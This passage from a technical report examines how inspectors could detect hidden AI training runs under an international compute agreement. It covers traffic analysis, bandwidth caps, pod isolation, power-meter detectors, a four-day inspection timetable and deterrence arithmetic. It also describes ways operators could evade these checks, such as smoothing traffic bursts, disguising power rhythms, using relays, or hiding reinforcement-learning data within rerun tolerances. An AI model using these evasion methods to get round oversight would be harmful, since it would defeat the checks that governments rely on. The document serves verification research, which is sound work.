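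The size of a backup depends on how much data has changed since the last one, while the size of a training update depends on the size of the model, which normally stays the same. If two sites exchange 336 gigabytes every 17 minutes for a month, and the amount hardly varies, the transfers are unlikely to be backups.

A distributed run may not show all six signs. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the bursts into a fairly even flow, SPICE keeps changing which partners exchange data, and reinforcement learning sends far more data one way than the other. Inspectors can treat several signs together as a reason to ask questions, but they can't clear a link just because one sign is missing.

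### What studies of encrypted traffic have found

The strongest results come from inside a training cluster. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic tool built for a company that rents out GPUs and can't see what its customers run on them. The tool uses a map of which GPUs are in which server, along with flow records that give the time, size, duration, sender and receiver of each transfer.

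The method first puts GPUs that exchange data into the same group, since GPUs working on different jobs don't need to communicate. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. For each pair of GPUs, it uses the longer gaps between transfers to tell where one training step ends and the next begins. If all of a pair's transfers within a step are the same size, the pair is probably passing intermediate results between layers. If the sizes vary, it is probably exchanging gradients.

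The tool used one minute of records to find 19 training jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the team confirmed the jobs with the users. The tool correctly identified the type of exchange for every pair in five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. It also reconstructed the timing of a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3%.

Inspectors at a perimeter would have a harder task than Jiang and colleagues, who could see which GPUs were exchanging data. In an encrypted tunnel between two sites, thousands of these exchanges merge into one stream. The repeating pattern of training steps might still be detectable, because all the GPUs exchange gradients at about the same point in each step, but that remains untested. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test whether the tool could tell training from serving users.

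Two other studies look at federated learning over wireless networks. In federated learning, separate devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange updates, much as DiLoCo sites do. *FLARE* (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted Wi-Fi packets to infer what type of neural network the devices were training. *FLINT* (2026) did something similar with 5G radio signals, without access to individual packets. Both studies assume that training is under way, which is what inspectors want to find out.

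Researchers have studied customer traffic more closely. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines what an observer can learn from packet sizes, directions, timing and bursts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark that identified, with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which model was answering, and an earlier attack that reconstructed 27% of a chatbot's encrypted responses. Customer traffic is therefore fairly easy to recognize, and this could help inspectors separate it from other traffic. But the same results mean that a detailed timing record could expose what customers wrote, so an operator has good reason to object to such a record.

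### The bandwidth-limit experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's July 2026 test of a bandwidth cap used two servers with four Nvidia A100 GPUs in total. They also measured how much traffic passed between the servers during training and during serving.

For ordinary training, they used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Neither server kept all the weights, so the servers had to collect the missing ones and exchange gradients at every step. They also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, in which the servers exchanged updates every 500 local steps. For serving, they ran a 70-billion-parameter text model, an image generator and a video generator.

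| Workload | Average traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo, 500 local steps | None between exchanges, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Text answers | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Under 1 MB/s, with long gaps |

One of their graphs shows ordinary training at about 1 GB/s instead, which is still about 100,000 times the text traffic. DiLoCo cut the total data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still thousands of times larger than the text traffic and easily exceeded the 1 MB/s alarm threshold. The real bursts were probably shorter and faster than the table shows, because the graphs show five-minute averages of the monitor's 15-second readings.

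A hard cap of 1 MB/s is very restrictive for these methods. An uncompressed update for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per value, is 16 gigabytes and would take about four and a half hours to send. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, it would shrink to about 220 megabytes and take less than four minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic form of DiLoCo and say they don't know whether a dangerous run could manage with much less traffic. The result is good evidence against an operator who uses ordinary training or basic DiLoCo, but much weaker against one who uses the best published compression.

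The text test was also a light load, with one answer of about 500 words every two seconds. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated a similar gap for a 671-billion-parameter model on a busy rack of 72 GPUs. Ordinary training would need on the order of 100 gigabytes per second and serving about 1.4 megabytes per second, again a difference of roughly 100,000 times. A busy rack would therefore exceed the 1 MB/s cap just by serving text, so the cap has to rise with the number of accelerators behind it.

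The test has other limitations that matter for real sites. The servers used ordinary Ethernet, and the models were small. The test included no research experiments, weather simulations or other work that fits neither category. It also left out reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of extra weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a cap may not stop either method.

### From two servers to the edge of a site

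Customer traffic at the edge of a large site can be far larger than training traffic. The earlier estimate for 200,000 accelerators serving text was 600 gigabits per second. A training run of the 671-billion-parameter model with 100 local steps and 4-bit values needs 2.7 gigabits per second, or 0.45% of that. Serving traffic grows with the number of accelerators, but a training site can combine its results internally and send one update, however many accelerators worked on it.

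The total volume therefore can't reveal such a run. A one-third drop in customer traffic at night would be 200 gigabits per second, about 74 times the run's traffic.

Regular timing could help inspectors detect a distributed run. Suppose the sites send each update in one minute, at 45 gigabits per second, and customer traffic fluctuates from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 30 gigabits per second. A single burst is only 1.5 standard deviations high and easy to miss. But the sites exchange updates about 86 times a day. If inspectors divide the day's traffic record into cycles as long as the interval between exchanges and average them, the random fluctuations shrink to 30/√86, or about 3.2 gigabits per second, while the burst stays at 45, which is now about 14 standard deviations. The method works only if the interval stays constant and the fluctuations are independent, and it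 fails if the operator spreads each update evenly over the interval.

Sorting the traffic by destination is more reliable. A direct fiber between two sites carries no customer traffic, so the operator would have to explain a steady 2.7 gigabits per second as backups or something similar. On a connection to the public internet, few individual users would receive that much for weeks. The method is less reliable when the operator has large business customers or sends its customer traffic through another company's network, because many users then share a few addresses.

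The alternative is to measure each pod's traffic separately. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 accelerators sends 0.77 gigabits per second when it serves text. If each pod trained its own copy of the model, with the same settings as before, it would send 2.7 gigabits per second, three and a half times as much. Sparse updates would reduce this to 147 megabits per second, about a fifth of the serving traffic, so a counter might miss them.

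### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting each pod instead of only measuring it. The company develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

Operators would divide a site into pods just large enough to serve the biggest model currently allowed. In the example, a pod is a rack of 72 GPUs with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, serving a model with 6 trillion parameters. A device at the edge of each pod would limit traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. Pods couldn't contact each other directly. A router that both sides had agreed on would send each incoming request to a random pod, so one pod couldn't reliably deliver data to another. Cameras, special server enclosures, random inspections and measures against wireless links would protect the equipment.

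Lucid Computing estimates that a busy pod reads up to 450,000 tokens and writes about 100,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, as in Cankaya's estimate, 200,000 GPUs would write about 560 gigabits per second. That is close to the 600 gigabits used above, although Lucid Computing's own traffic figures assume much less packaging. The pod caps at such a site would total about 2.8 terabits per second, more than twice what an ordinary split run needs. This combined limit is much too high to stop training, so the design depends on keeping the pods apart.

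The estimate of how much the design would slow training concerns a 60-trillion-parameter model, ten times larger than the pods are meant to serve. Its weights, and the gradients and optimizer state that training keeps in memory with them, would have to be spread over at least 16 pods, which would pass intermediate results to each other for every token. The slowdown is at least

I = τ · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · β).

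Here τ is the number of tokens per second that a pod could process without a cap (12,000), and S is the number of pods that share one copy of the model (16). Each token crosses every boundary between pods twice, once in each direction, carrying b bytes each time (8,192 after fourfold compression). The share of pods that hold the right layers is f (1/16), and β is the cap (125 million bytes per second). These values give about 377, which Lucid Computing presents as a floor of about 350. An operator would need 350 times as many GPUs or 350 times as long for the same work.

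Without random routing, f is 1 and the slowdown falls to about 24. An operator could reduce the slowdown nearly as much by putting pods with the same layers behind one router, so under the design, auditors control which pods belong to which router and reshuffle them regularly.

The figure of 350 comes from an AI-generated appendix, and nobody had built or attacked the system when Lucid Computing published it. The formula is simple enough to check, and many of the assumptions favor the operator. But the protection applies only to models too large for one pod. In the appendix, training takes at least 8 bytes of memory per parameter, so a pod's fast memory is enough to train a model with up to about 1.7 trillion parameters. Lucid Computing says its design doesn't cover models that fit in a pod, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning within a pod. The sparse run of the 671-billion-parameter model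 needs only about a seventh of the cap, and random routing is little obstacle if every pod needs the same update.

A tighter cap would help against smaller models. Lucid Computing puts text traffic at no more than about 6 megabytes (48 megabits) per second for a pod, and allows for ten times as much because users may send images. A site that agreed to handle only text could accept a cap of about a third of the bandwidth the sparse run needs.

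Operators would also have to change how they serve models. When a model needs to search the web or run a program, a machine outside the pod would have to do this and send the result back as a new request. That request may go to a different pod, so it would have to include the whole conversation again. Operators also couldn't send KV caches directly between pods.

### Small sites on the open internet

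Rahman is much more pessimistic about traffic monitoring, rating its effectiveness "very low" against both states and private groups. The rating is for internet providers looking for small, undeclared sites among all their customers. Because the traffic is encrypted, providers can see only its volume and routing. In Rahman's simulation, sites with no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s each can together complete a run of 10²⁵ operations while using less than 40 megabits per second per site. The average American household connection can upload at 57 megabits per second. Operators with this much spare capacity could make the traffic irregular without slowing the run, and relays could hide which sites were communicating. Rahman says more research is needed, but thinks those who want to hide have the advantage. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly warns that each site in a low-communication run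 can look like a non-AI workload.

This is consistent with the experiment. Forty megabits per second is 5 megabytes per second, five times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap and about 500 times their text traffic. That flow would set off an alarm on a link reserved for a few known machines but go unnoticed among the traffic of millions of households.

Rahman's results also suggest that tight bandwidth caps work where inspectors can impose them. Cutting each simulated site's bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second, still slightly more than the cap in the experiment, made the hardware about 90 times as expensive. Rahman rejects caps mainly because they would have to apply to everyone's internet connection, but an agreement about known data centers could apply them only to those sites.

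Inspectors need other ways to find small sites, such as monitoring electricity use, which Parshall (2026) examines in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less electricity at night than during the day. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had demand as steady as an AI site's. A small AI site with its own electricity meter would therefore stand out.

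The electricity use of a factory or large office can mask a site behind its meter. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden accelerators, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 hidden sites to finish within two years, so around 2,650 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, which raises the number of inspections to about 24,000 a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. These estimates assume that inspectors recognize every hidden site they visit and can trust the electricity data, so they apply to a government policing its own territory, not to one searching for sites in a rival state.

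### The objection from reinforcement learning

Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication may do little against reinforcement learning. A developer could use its declared accelerators to generate the model's attempts at tasks, which would look like serving users. It could then update the weights in secret data centers with perhaps 5% of its computing power. Clymer thinks intelligence agencies could easily miss that share, since their past estimates of tanks, warheads and similar assets had a median error of up to 15%.

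The developer still has to move new weights into the declared sites and attempts out of them. Clymer assumes that each rack is capped at 100 kilobytes per second and that inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to check the answers. Existing prototypes of this check tolerate mismatches in about 1% of the output, so the developer could use that 1% to send out attempts by an undeclared model without raising suspicion. This may be enough, because several studies suggest that training on only the most informative few percent of attempts works nearly as well as training on all of them.

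The incoming weights look like a bigger obstacle. The table shows how long a single link would take to carry various transfers for the 671-billion-parameter model.

| Cap | Sparse update, 18.4 GB | 4-bit update, 336 GB | New weights, 671 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kB/s (Clymer) | 2.1 days | 39 days | 78 days |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 5.1 hours | 3.9 days | 7.8 days |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 2.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.5 hours |

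Clymer's scenario avoids the 78 days by splitting the model into small experts that work independently. A 3-gigabyte expert takes about eight hours to send at 100 kilobytes per second, a delay that Clymer thinks reinforcement learning can probably tolerate. It's less clear that a model divided this way would perform as well as a single large one.

Clymer proposes three countermeasures and thinks any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms impractical:

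- Inspectors could confirm that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the site's computation or memory, which leaves too little for generating attempts in secret.
- They could have the accelerators' memory erased every few minutes, before even a 3-gigabyte expert finished arriving. The declared model would return through a separate fast channel that accepts only approved models.
- They could make the rerun of declared work so exact that less than 0.01% of the output remained unexplained. In published results, training gets worse once developers keep only a sixteenth of the attempts, and this limit would let out only one in 10,000.

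Clymer first wrote that none of these was obviously feasible at short notice. According to a later note in the same article, they are feasible, and prototypes of some are expected within months. Clymer also warns that developers with very capable AI might find training methods that need even less communication.

On links without a cap, operators could be required to declare every model they load and give inspectors its hash. A site that generates attempts needs fresh weights so often that it would have to declare new hashes far more frequently than a site that only serves users. This rule doesn't depend on telling the two activities apart by their traffic, which may become harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart by monitoring chips as the two become more alike.

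The objection seems right about the attempts, since inspectors can't recognize them from traffic volume. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so limits on communication can still hinder pretraining a new one.

### Training rhythms in the power supply

Power use can show whether the accelerators inside a perimeter are training. During each training step they compute at full power and then draw less while they exchange results, so a building's power can rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts. On simulated data, it recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate when the site was serving users. The detector needs only two power readings per second, from a meter that inspectors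 can attach to the building's supply cable.

Measurements taken closer to the chips can be more accurate but are less practical. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, using a probe that took 10 million readings per second on a single chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' own sensors and reached 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when they were disguised, according to Kimpson and colleagues. An operator could also falsify the sensor readings.

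Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm at the building's meter. Varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective and hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs. In a test on a small model, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

Inspectors might learn whether two buildings are working on the same run by comparing their power meters, which a single meter can't show. In an ordinary split run, neither site can start the next step until both have exchanged gradients, so the rhythms in their power draw should speed up and slow down together. In low-communication training, each site keeps its own rhythm, but if both stop to exchange updates, their power should drop whenever a burst of traffic crosses the link. Covenant-72B paused for 70 seconds after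 every 20 minutes of training. If the sites kept training during the exchange, their power wouldn't drop this way.

Kimpson and colleagues didn't test comparisons between sites. All their detection results come from simulations, mostly because companies don't publish power data from whole buildings. They looked for steps lasting roughly one to two seconds, so detecting a run with 10-second steps would require searching for slower rhythms.

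### How many alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites, one of which has a hidden training run. This example uses the error rates for power meters because none of the traffic studies above gives a rate for encrypted links between data centers.

If the false-alarm rate is 1% for each five-minute period, each innocent site would set off about 2.9 false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The 99 innocent sites together would set off about 285 a day, and inspectors couldn't investigate them all.

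Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the periods and raising an alarm only when the evidence has built up. That limits the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% per site, however long inspectors watch, and is the method that caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. If a share s of the sites is cheating, the test catches a cheating site with probability d, and it wrongly flags an innocent one with probability a, the chance that an alarm is real is

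P = s·d / (s·d + (1 − s)·a).

With s = 0.01, d = 0.87 and a = 0.001, this gives about 90%. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Situation | Chance that a flagged site is hiding a run |
|---|---|
| 100 sites, one hiding a run | 90% |
| 1,000 sites, one hiding a run | 47% |
| 100 sites, one hiding a run, five with lawful work that always triggers the alarm | 15% |
| The same, after operators have explained four of the five | 44% |

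Lawful activities that resemble a distributed run cause most of the false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues name several, including large batches of stored requests, machines that only read prompts, and power controllers that switch on and off regularly. The 0.1% false-alarm rate doesn't include them, because it covers only random errors in their simulation of a site that serves users. A better meter wouldn't remove these alarms, but if an operator declares its regular jobs in advance and inspectors can check them, those jobs no longer need to cause an investigation each time.

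A traffic test could rule out more innocent sites. Suppose it flags 90% of split runs and 5% of innocent sites, figures invented for illustration, and inspectors act only when both tests raise an alarm. In the case with five unexplained look-alikes, the chance that a flagged site is hiding a run rises from 15% to about 75%. This calculation assumes that innocent sites trigger the two alarms independently, which may not hold. A nightly job that processes a large batch of documents and then sends the results to another site could easily trigger both.

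## What walls and guards still do, and how an inspection would proceed

Taps, and bandwidth caps like the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, work only if data has no other way out of the building, so inspectors still need guards, locked doors and searches. Cankaya considers physical containment necessary alongside the taps but treats it as a separate engineering problem.

### What the building has to guarantee

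*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists what guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch continuously: the outer boundary, the people who enter and leave, the devices they handle inside, the taps' cabling, and any suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers. From time to time, inspectors would also check a random sample of the splitters, sensors and seals, and confirm who made each device. The operator may insist that every inspection team include people of different backgrounds who watch one another.

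Physical security also protects the operator from altered taps. Inspectors who wanted to steal secrets could slip one in among the genuine taps before installation, so Cankaya suggests keeping the taps under surveillance all the way to the data center.

Guards also control what comes in. Someone who delivers a truckload of accelerators enlarges the site without using a link, and a training run that fits inside the building may not need a link either. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway prevents the results of hidden work from being removed, but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. This may matter more as hardware gets denser. Cankaya thinks a single rack of 576 GPUs, a design then upcoming, could pretrain what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. The chips in such a rack would communicate over copper, which is hard to tap. Someone would still have to get the finished model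 out of the building, but could carry it on a disk.

### A fence, the links, or both

Suppose again that an agreement forbids training runs on more than 60,000 chips. If only a fence defines the perimeter, inspectors do roughly what MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes: they visit data centers, count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. If only network links define it, inspectors tap every declared cable but can't go past the room where the cables enter.

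| Case | Fence only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 100,000 chips | A count shows that the site could break the limit | A run inside the site may cross no link | A count, and a record of what leaves |
| Two linked campuses with 50,000 chips each | Each count is within the limit | Traffic may suggest joint work, but nobody can count the chips | Inspectors follow the link and count 100,000 |
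| Many small sites with 16 chips each | No known site to enter | Traffic resembles a household's | Little, until someone finds the first site |
| A secret facility | Nothing | Nothing, unless it exchanges data with a declared site | The same as with links only |

The two linked campuses are the strongest case for combining the perimeters. Inspectors can use the link to find the other campus, but they have to go there to count the chips, because a traffic flow of 2.7 gigabits per second could come from 5,000 accelerators or 50,000.

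Neither perimeter helps much with small scattered sites until someone finds one. Rahman expects that evidence from a single site could then expose the rest of the operation. Traffic records could help by showing which addresses the site exchanged data with, though these might only be relays. Some training methods continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections of all the suspected sites instead of inspecting them one at a time.

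A secret facility that trains a model by itself is outside both perimeters. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching for such facilities using infrared satellite images, records of electricity use, customs data on imported chips, and reports of large payments. They recommend combining several of these methods because an operator may be able to defeat any one of them, for example by building underground. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that the scheme fails if a state can build data centers that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed, and called this an important upstream problem whose solutions looked more political than technical.

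### What the parties must agree beforehand

In the opening example, the inspectors had no authority to enter the second town. An agreement would have to give them access to the far end of any link that leaves a declared site, on the same short notice as the site itself. If another company owns the building there, national law would have to bind that company as well. If the building is in a country outside the agreement, the parties may have to cap or forbid the link, since inspectors would have no right to inspect the far end.

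Inspectors also need access to carriers. A carrier won't normally hand over customer files at a foreign inspector's request, so its government needs the power to compel it, with a deadline and a person on call. Without this, the inspection could be over before the carrier's lawyers reply.

The agreement should say what happens if the operator refuses. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal hides a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Such a rule seems especially useful for the far end of a link, because an operator with something to hide there would rather argue about access than allow a count.

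The chemical weapons rule that exempts departing people and private cars from searches would have to change, because a disk fits in a pocket.

### Four days at two linked campuses

No AI agreement contains an inspection procedure of this kind. The timetable below is a reconstruction based on the chemical weapons rules, the tap designs, and the investigative steps that Baker and colleagues describe. The hours are estimates.

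The operator has declared 50,000 accelerators at each campus, working on separate jobs. It has also declared the link in the specimen entry, which it says carries a nightly 20-terabyte backup from the first campus to the second. The inspectors' counters have recorded more traffic than that for three weeks.

At hour 0, inspectors simultaneously notify the government, the operator and the carrier, and name both campuses. From then on, nobody may add, move or reconfigure a link, or delete a log. The carrier may repair a cut cable but must report the repair. The accelerators keep running, because stopping them would remove the traffic that inspectors want to examine. The counters will also record whether the unexplained traffic stops minutes after the notice.

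*Hours 0 to 12.* While the teams travel, the operator sends them hashes of its router settings, job schedules and traffic logs from both campuses. The hashes can't show whether the files were falsified beforehand. Guards record everyone who leaves and check them for storage devices.

*Hours 12 to 24.* Two teams enter the campuses at the same time, because someone could unplug a cable or swap a card during the hour or so a single team would need to drive between them. Each team starts with the patch panels, the boards where technicians connect cables by hand, because those connections are the easiest to change. The inspectors photograph every panel and record where each cable goes. At the optical terminal they should find two 800-gigabit cards, two empty slots and two wavelengths in use, with the seals on the dark pair intact. They also repeat the reflectometer tests and compare the traces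 with the stored ones.

Between hours 24 and 48, the teams copy the logs at both ends into storage that neither side can open alone. Each set of logs can be checked against the other. Light crosses 81 kilometers of fiber in about 0.4 milliseconds, so if the clocks agree, a burst of data that leaves one campus should appear at the other almost immediately. If it appears in only one log, a log is wrong, a counter has failed, or data has joined or left the fiber along the way.

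Other inspectors count accelerators. At 72 accelerators per rack, each campus has about 700 racks. One pair of inspectors spending two minutes on each rack would need about 23 hours per campus. Meanwhile, the carrier lists every fiber and circuit that ends at either address, along with any repairs and upgrades in the past year.

*Hours 48 to 60.* Inspectors compare the measurements with the declaration.

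| Direction | Declared per day | Measured per day | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First campus to second | 20 TB | 49 TB | 29 TB |
| Second campus to first | 0 | 29 TB | 29 TB |

The unexplained data crosses in both directions in about 86 bursts a day, each of 336 gigabytes. That is what the 671-billion-parameter run would send with 100 local steps and 4-bit values.

*Hours 60 to 96.* Inspectors question the operator about what remains. They ask staff at each campus the same questions separately, and keep to a narrow subject agreed in advance so that the interviews aren't used to collect trade secrets. If the operator says that the two campuses copy a database to each other, inspectors challenge some of the recorded hashes, and the sealed facility compares the original data with the database. This takes much less computation than repeating a training step, so an honest operator can clear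 itself quickly.

Four days is probably optimistic for a first inspection. It also assumes that the taps and counters were in place months earlier.

### Deterring an operator who wants to stay hidden

An operator who openly breaks the agreement doesn't need to hide a link. Inspections are aimed at what cryptographers call a *covert adversary*, someone who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes the idea from a paper by Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

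p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L is what detection would cost the cheater, and G is the expected gain. If detection costs eight times the expected gain, any chance above 12.5% is enough.

Random checks can raise p greatly. The run in the example would make 8,640 exchanges in 100 days. If inspectors had a 0.1% chance of examining each exchange, and recognized any they examined, they would have a 99.98% chance of catching at least one.

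This calculation treats every check as an independent chance of detection, which is doubtful. According to the overview itself, a state could rehearse on a private copy of the monitoring system and use only methods that had worked reliably. A disguise that works on the first exchange will then probably work on the next 8,639. Different kinds of evidence, such as traffic counters, power meters and interviews, should add more to p than thousands of samples from one tap.

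Inspectors also have to detect the run before the operator finishes and copies the model, because a penalty after that can't undo the gain. And G may be enormous if a government believes that a more capable AI system would give it a lasting military advantage. A commenter added that the reasoning only applies to someone who fears getting caught, and a misaligned AI system may not.

### Telling a fault from a violation

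Detection deters an operator only if others accept that a violation took place. If q is the chance that they accept a real detection, the condition becomes p × q × L > G. With a 90% chance of detection and a 10% chance of acceptance, the product is 9%, below the 12.5% needed above. The operator can then expect to gain by cheating and blaming the equipment.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats ambiguous hash mismatches as a central problem. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If inspectors excuse every mismatch, they no longer deter cheating, but if they treat every bug as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

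The overview therefore proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on a limit for faults in the inspectors' own equipment, because a device that fails on purpose can leak one bit of information each time. A commenter replied that the detector determines the rate of false alarms, and that no later procedure can identify culprits more reliably than that rate allows. That seems right if all the evidence comes from one detector. But at two linked campuses, inspectors have some independent evidence, since a broken counter would normally affect only one end. Both counters in the example show the same 29 terabytes, so a broken counter is an unlikely explanation, and the dispute is about what the data was.

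Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, each more costly or intrusive than the last. At the two campuses, the steps might look like this:

1. *Clarification.* Inspectors ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides. Arms control agreements have used such commissions to settle misunderstandings.
2. *Focused investigation.* They take more samples and interview more people. Nuclear inspectors sometimes repeat the entire inventory of a facility after an ambiguous result. The equivalent here would be a complete recount of the accelerators, which would be disruptive enough to encourage careful record-keeping.
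3. *More disclosure.* The sealed facility normally releases only a yes or no, which is a single bit. The parties could let it release a few kilobytes, enough to explain a mismatch but also enough to leak an algorithm or some training data. People could then read the operator's declarations directly, starting with its own employees and ending with the inspectors.
4. *A pause.* Baker and colleagues mean switching off some or all of the accelerators. With a network perimeter, inspectors could first ask for the link alone to go dark. The two halves of a run could no longer synchronize, while each campus could keep serving customers over its other connections.
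5. *Partial penalties.* The other parties impose a limited penalty even though some doubt remains, so that an operator can't gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

Proving a violation doesn't establish who was responsible. The operator might blame a customer who rented the machines, and the government might blame the operator. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report, under which a company or government that should have been the first to notice the violation, and said nothing, would itself come under suspicion. This is reasonable for an operator that can see its own traffic, but it would be unfair to a carrier that leases out dark fiber and has no equipment on the line.

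### Other ways to check an agreement

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle check declared work, find hidden uses of known data centers, and find hidden data centers.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips keep signed records of what they computed | Current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that passes between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
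| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computation | Measurements from outside are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers expose a false story | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily check it |

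A network perimeter belongs to the second layer, but its taps are farther from the chips than most of the taps Baker and colleagues consider. They expect distant taps to capture less, and perhaps mainly to supplement rerunning samples of the declared work. The perimeter helps mostly with known data centers. To find hidden ones, the tap layer relies on tracking chips from the factory to their destruction.

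Baker and colleagues classify cameras, checks of building plans and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements, because they cannot complete a task alone or an operator could clearly get around them. This seems to understate the importance of physical security, since the taps are of little use if nobody has checked the building for other network links leading out.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a sensible cheater builds a hidden site, and better taps won't help. Smaller violations can also add up. An operator could use 35,000 undeclared accelerators at a known site and 35,000 at a hidden one. Each group would be under the limit of 60,000, but the total would be 70,000. They suggest halving the threshold for each search to 30,000, so that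 either search could catch this operator.

Rahman rates bandwidth caps and internet traffic monitoring poorly, and recommends the memory threshold, whistleblower programs, challenge inspections and a chip registry instead. These measures suit scattered training runs, which need many sites. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 4,706 sites.

Whistleblower programs work best when many people know about a violation. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 2% for two technicians who connect a cable, and 64% for 34 sites with three people each. Rahman takes as a model the US securities regulator's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would do the same for illegal chip exports. Rahman rates such programs highly against private groups but low against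 states, because one country's program can't easily reach employees of another country's government. Baker and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face meetings between inspectors and staff to make reports harder to suppress. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation, although AI may take longer to replace those who build and maintain the data centers.

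Rahman rates challenge inspections as moderately effective against both states and private groups. The precedent is the United States and Russia's inspections of nuclear facilities, which Rahman says took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

The chip registry gets the best overall rating, high against private groups and medium against states. Owners would report every purchase, transfer and disposal, and a server would check each chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometers from the server. That wouldn't show which of the two towns the chip was in. The towns are 67 kilometers apart, so the reply would have to arrive within about 0.4 milliseconds, which probably requires a server close by.

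Even with a reliable registry, inspectors would need to examine the link to learn whether the accelerators in the two towns were working on the same run. Rahman notes that many chips already in use can't confirm their locations and that engineers can't add this feature without suitable firmware. Since a training run can mix different kinds of chips, an operator could combine registered chips with older ones missing from the registry.
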